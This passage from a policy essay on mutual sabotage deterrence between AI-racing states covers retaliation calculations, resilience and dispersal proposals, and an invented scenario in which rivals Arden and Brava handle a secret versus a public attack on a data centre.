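| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concentrated in one place | 50% | 20% | 23 |
| Dispersed or quickly replaced | 10% | 5% | 140 |

In the first row, the gesture scores 5 + 0.5L and the strike in kind 12 + 0.2L. They are equal when 0.3L is 7, so L is about 23. A president who thought losing the contest was only slightly worse than a war would therefore bomb his rival's data centres. In the second row, the difference in risk is only 5 percentage points, so he would bomb them only if he thought losing was seven times as bad as a war.

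Secret rebuilding could also help a leader to accept a symbolic response. If it cut the chance of losing after a gesture from 50% to 30%, and everything else stayed as in the first row, the strike in kind would be better only if L were above 70. But this calculation leaves out the danger that the rival finds the new site and attacks again.

Critics of MAIM suggest several reasons why the lost months might matter less. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country wins everything. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere, and may be able to steal its rival's model if it falls behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much progress comes from better algorithms and hardware, which do not depend on any one site.

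RAND researchers have proposed making AI harder to disrupt. Mazarr recommends dispersing and hardening computing capacity and keeping some in reserve. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, and say their strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. If a country could lose any one site without falling far behind, its leaders could respond to an attack with only a symbolic gesture.

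Today's computing is still quite concentrated, though. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. A country would also have to replace more than chips, since new processors are of little use without a power connection. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, model a nation's AI power as also depending on electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and point out that each takes a different time to build up.

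Dispersal may also frighten the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, since a project that nobody can sabotage may look like a bid for dominance. Delaney suggests putting data centres in remote places, away from other important infrastructure, which could help under either view. He recommends this to people who want sabotage to remain possible but with less loss of life. It would also leave a struck government with fewer deaths to answer for.

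### One attack, told twice

The following scenario is invented, and its outcomes are analysis, not predictions. Arden and Brava are nuclear-armed rivals, and Arden's AI is three months ahead of Brava's. Brava fears that this AI will soon start designing its own successors, and disables the site where Arden is training it. The attack destroys five months of work, so Arden is now two months behind.

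**In the first version, the site is secret and nobody dies.** Arden's prime minister says a fire has damaged a government warehouse. Brava says nothing. About 40 people in Arden know what happened, and none of them wants a televised missile launch, because it would only make the public ask what it was for. The prime minister privately tells Brava that she knows who did it and will not pass off a second attack as a fire.

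The first week goes well, but the 40 insiders keep reminding her that the country is two months behind. She cannot rent replacement computers from a commercial company without revealing the programme, so she orders a new, better-protected site. Brava's spies notice the construction. They cannot tell whether Arden is trying to catch up or to race ahead, and some of Brava's generals want to attack before the site is finished.

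A better ending is possible if the two governments use the quiet to negotiate. Arden could propose that both countries limit the training of AI that does its own research, and tell its public that the limits were for safety. Brava would have achieved its aim, and Arden would not have to admit that an attack had changed its policy. Brava would have to accept similar limits, because Arden's insiders would not agree to stay two months behind for good. Each country would also need a way to check the other's compliance. If the story leaked a year later, the prime minister would be embarrassed about the warehouse, but the public would be angry about an old attack that had killed nobody.

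**In the second version, a company owns the site, the public knows about it, and nine engineers die.** Customers lose their services before dawn. The company confirms an attack by breakfast, and by evening the victims' photographs are on every news site. The prime minister cannot pass the attack off as a fire, so she promises that Brava "will regret this" without naming a target or a date.

Criminal charges and sanctions would probably look too weak after nine deaths. A strike on one of Brava's data centres might kill engineers there and put Brava's leaders under the same pressure to retaliate. She chooses a radar station on an uninhabited island and tells Brava, through a third government, when the missiles will come and that they carry conventional warheads. Afterwards she announces that Arden's response is complete unless Brava attacks again. Brava's broadcasters show a wrecked radar and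 say that Arden missed everything important. If nobody has died, Brava's government can choose not to retaliate.

Arden may recover faster in this version. The company can openly move the work to its other data centres and rent more machines, which wins back three of the five lost months. Arden is then one month ahead again, and the prime minister's advisers have less reason to want a second strike. But the dead engineers are harder to replace than the machines. If they were the people who knew how to train the model, Arden might stay behind much longer.

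The second version is more dangerous in its first days, because the public wants a missile strike and a missile can go astray. The first may be more dangerous over the following months, because a gesture can calm a crowd but would do little for 40 people counting the months until Brava's AI was out of reach. In both versions, Brava could make restraint easier by privately saying it would accept Arden's return to parity. Brava would first have to decide whether it could live with that, since an attacker that wanted to keep Arden behind permanently would have nothing to offer.
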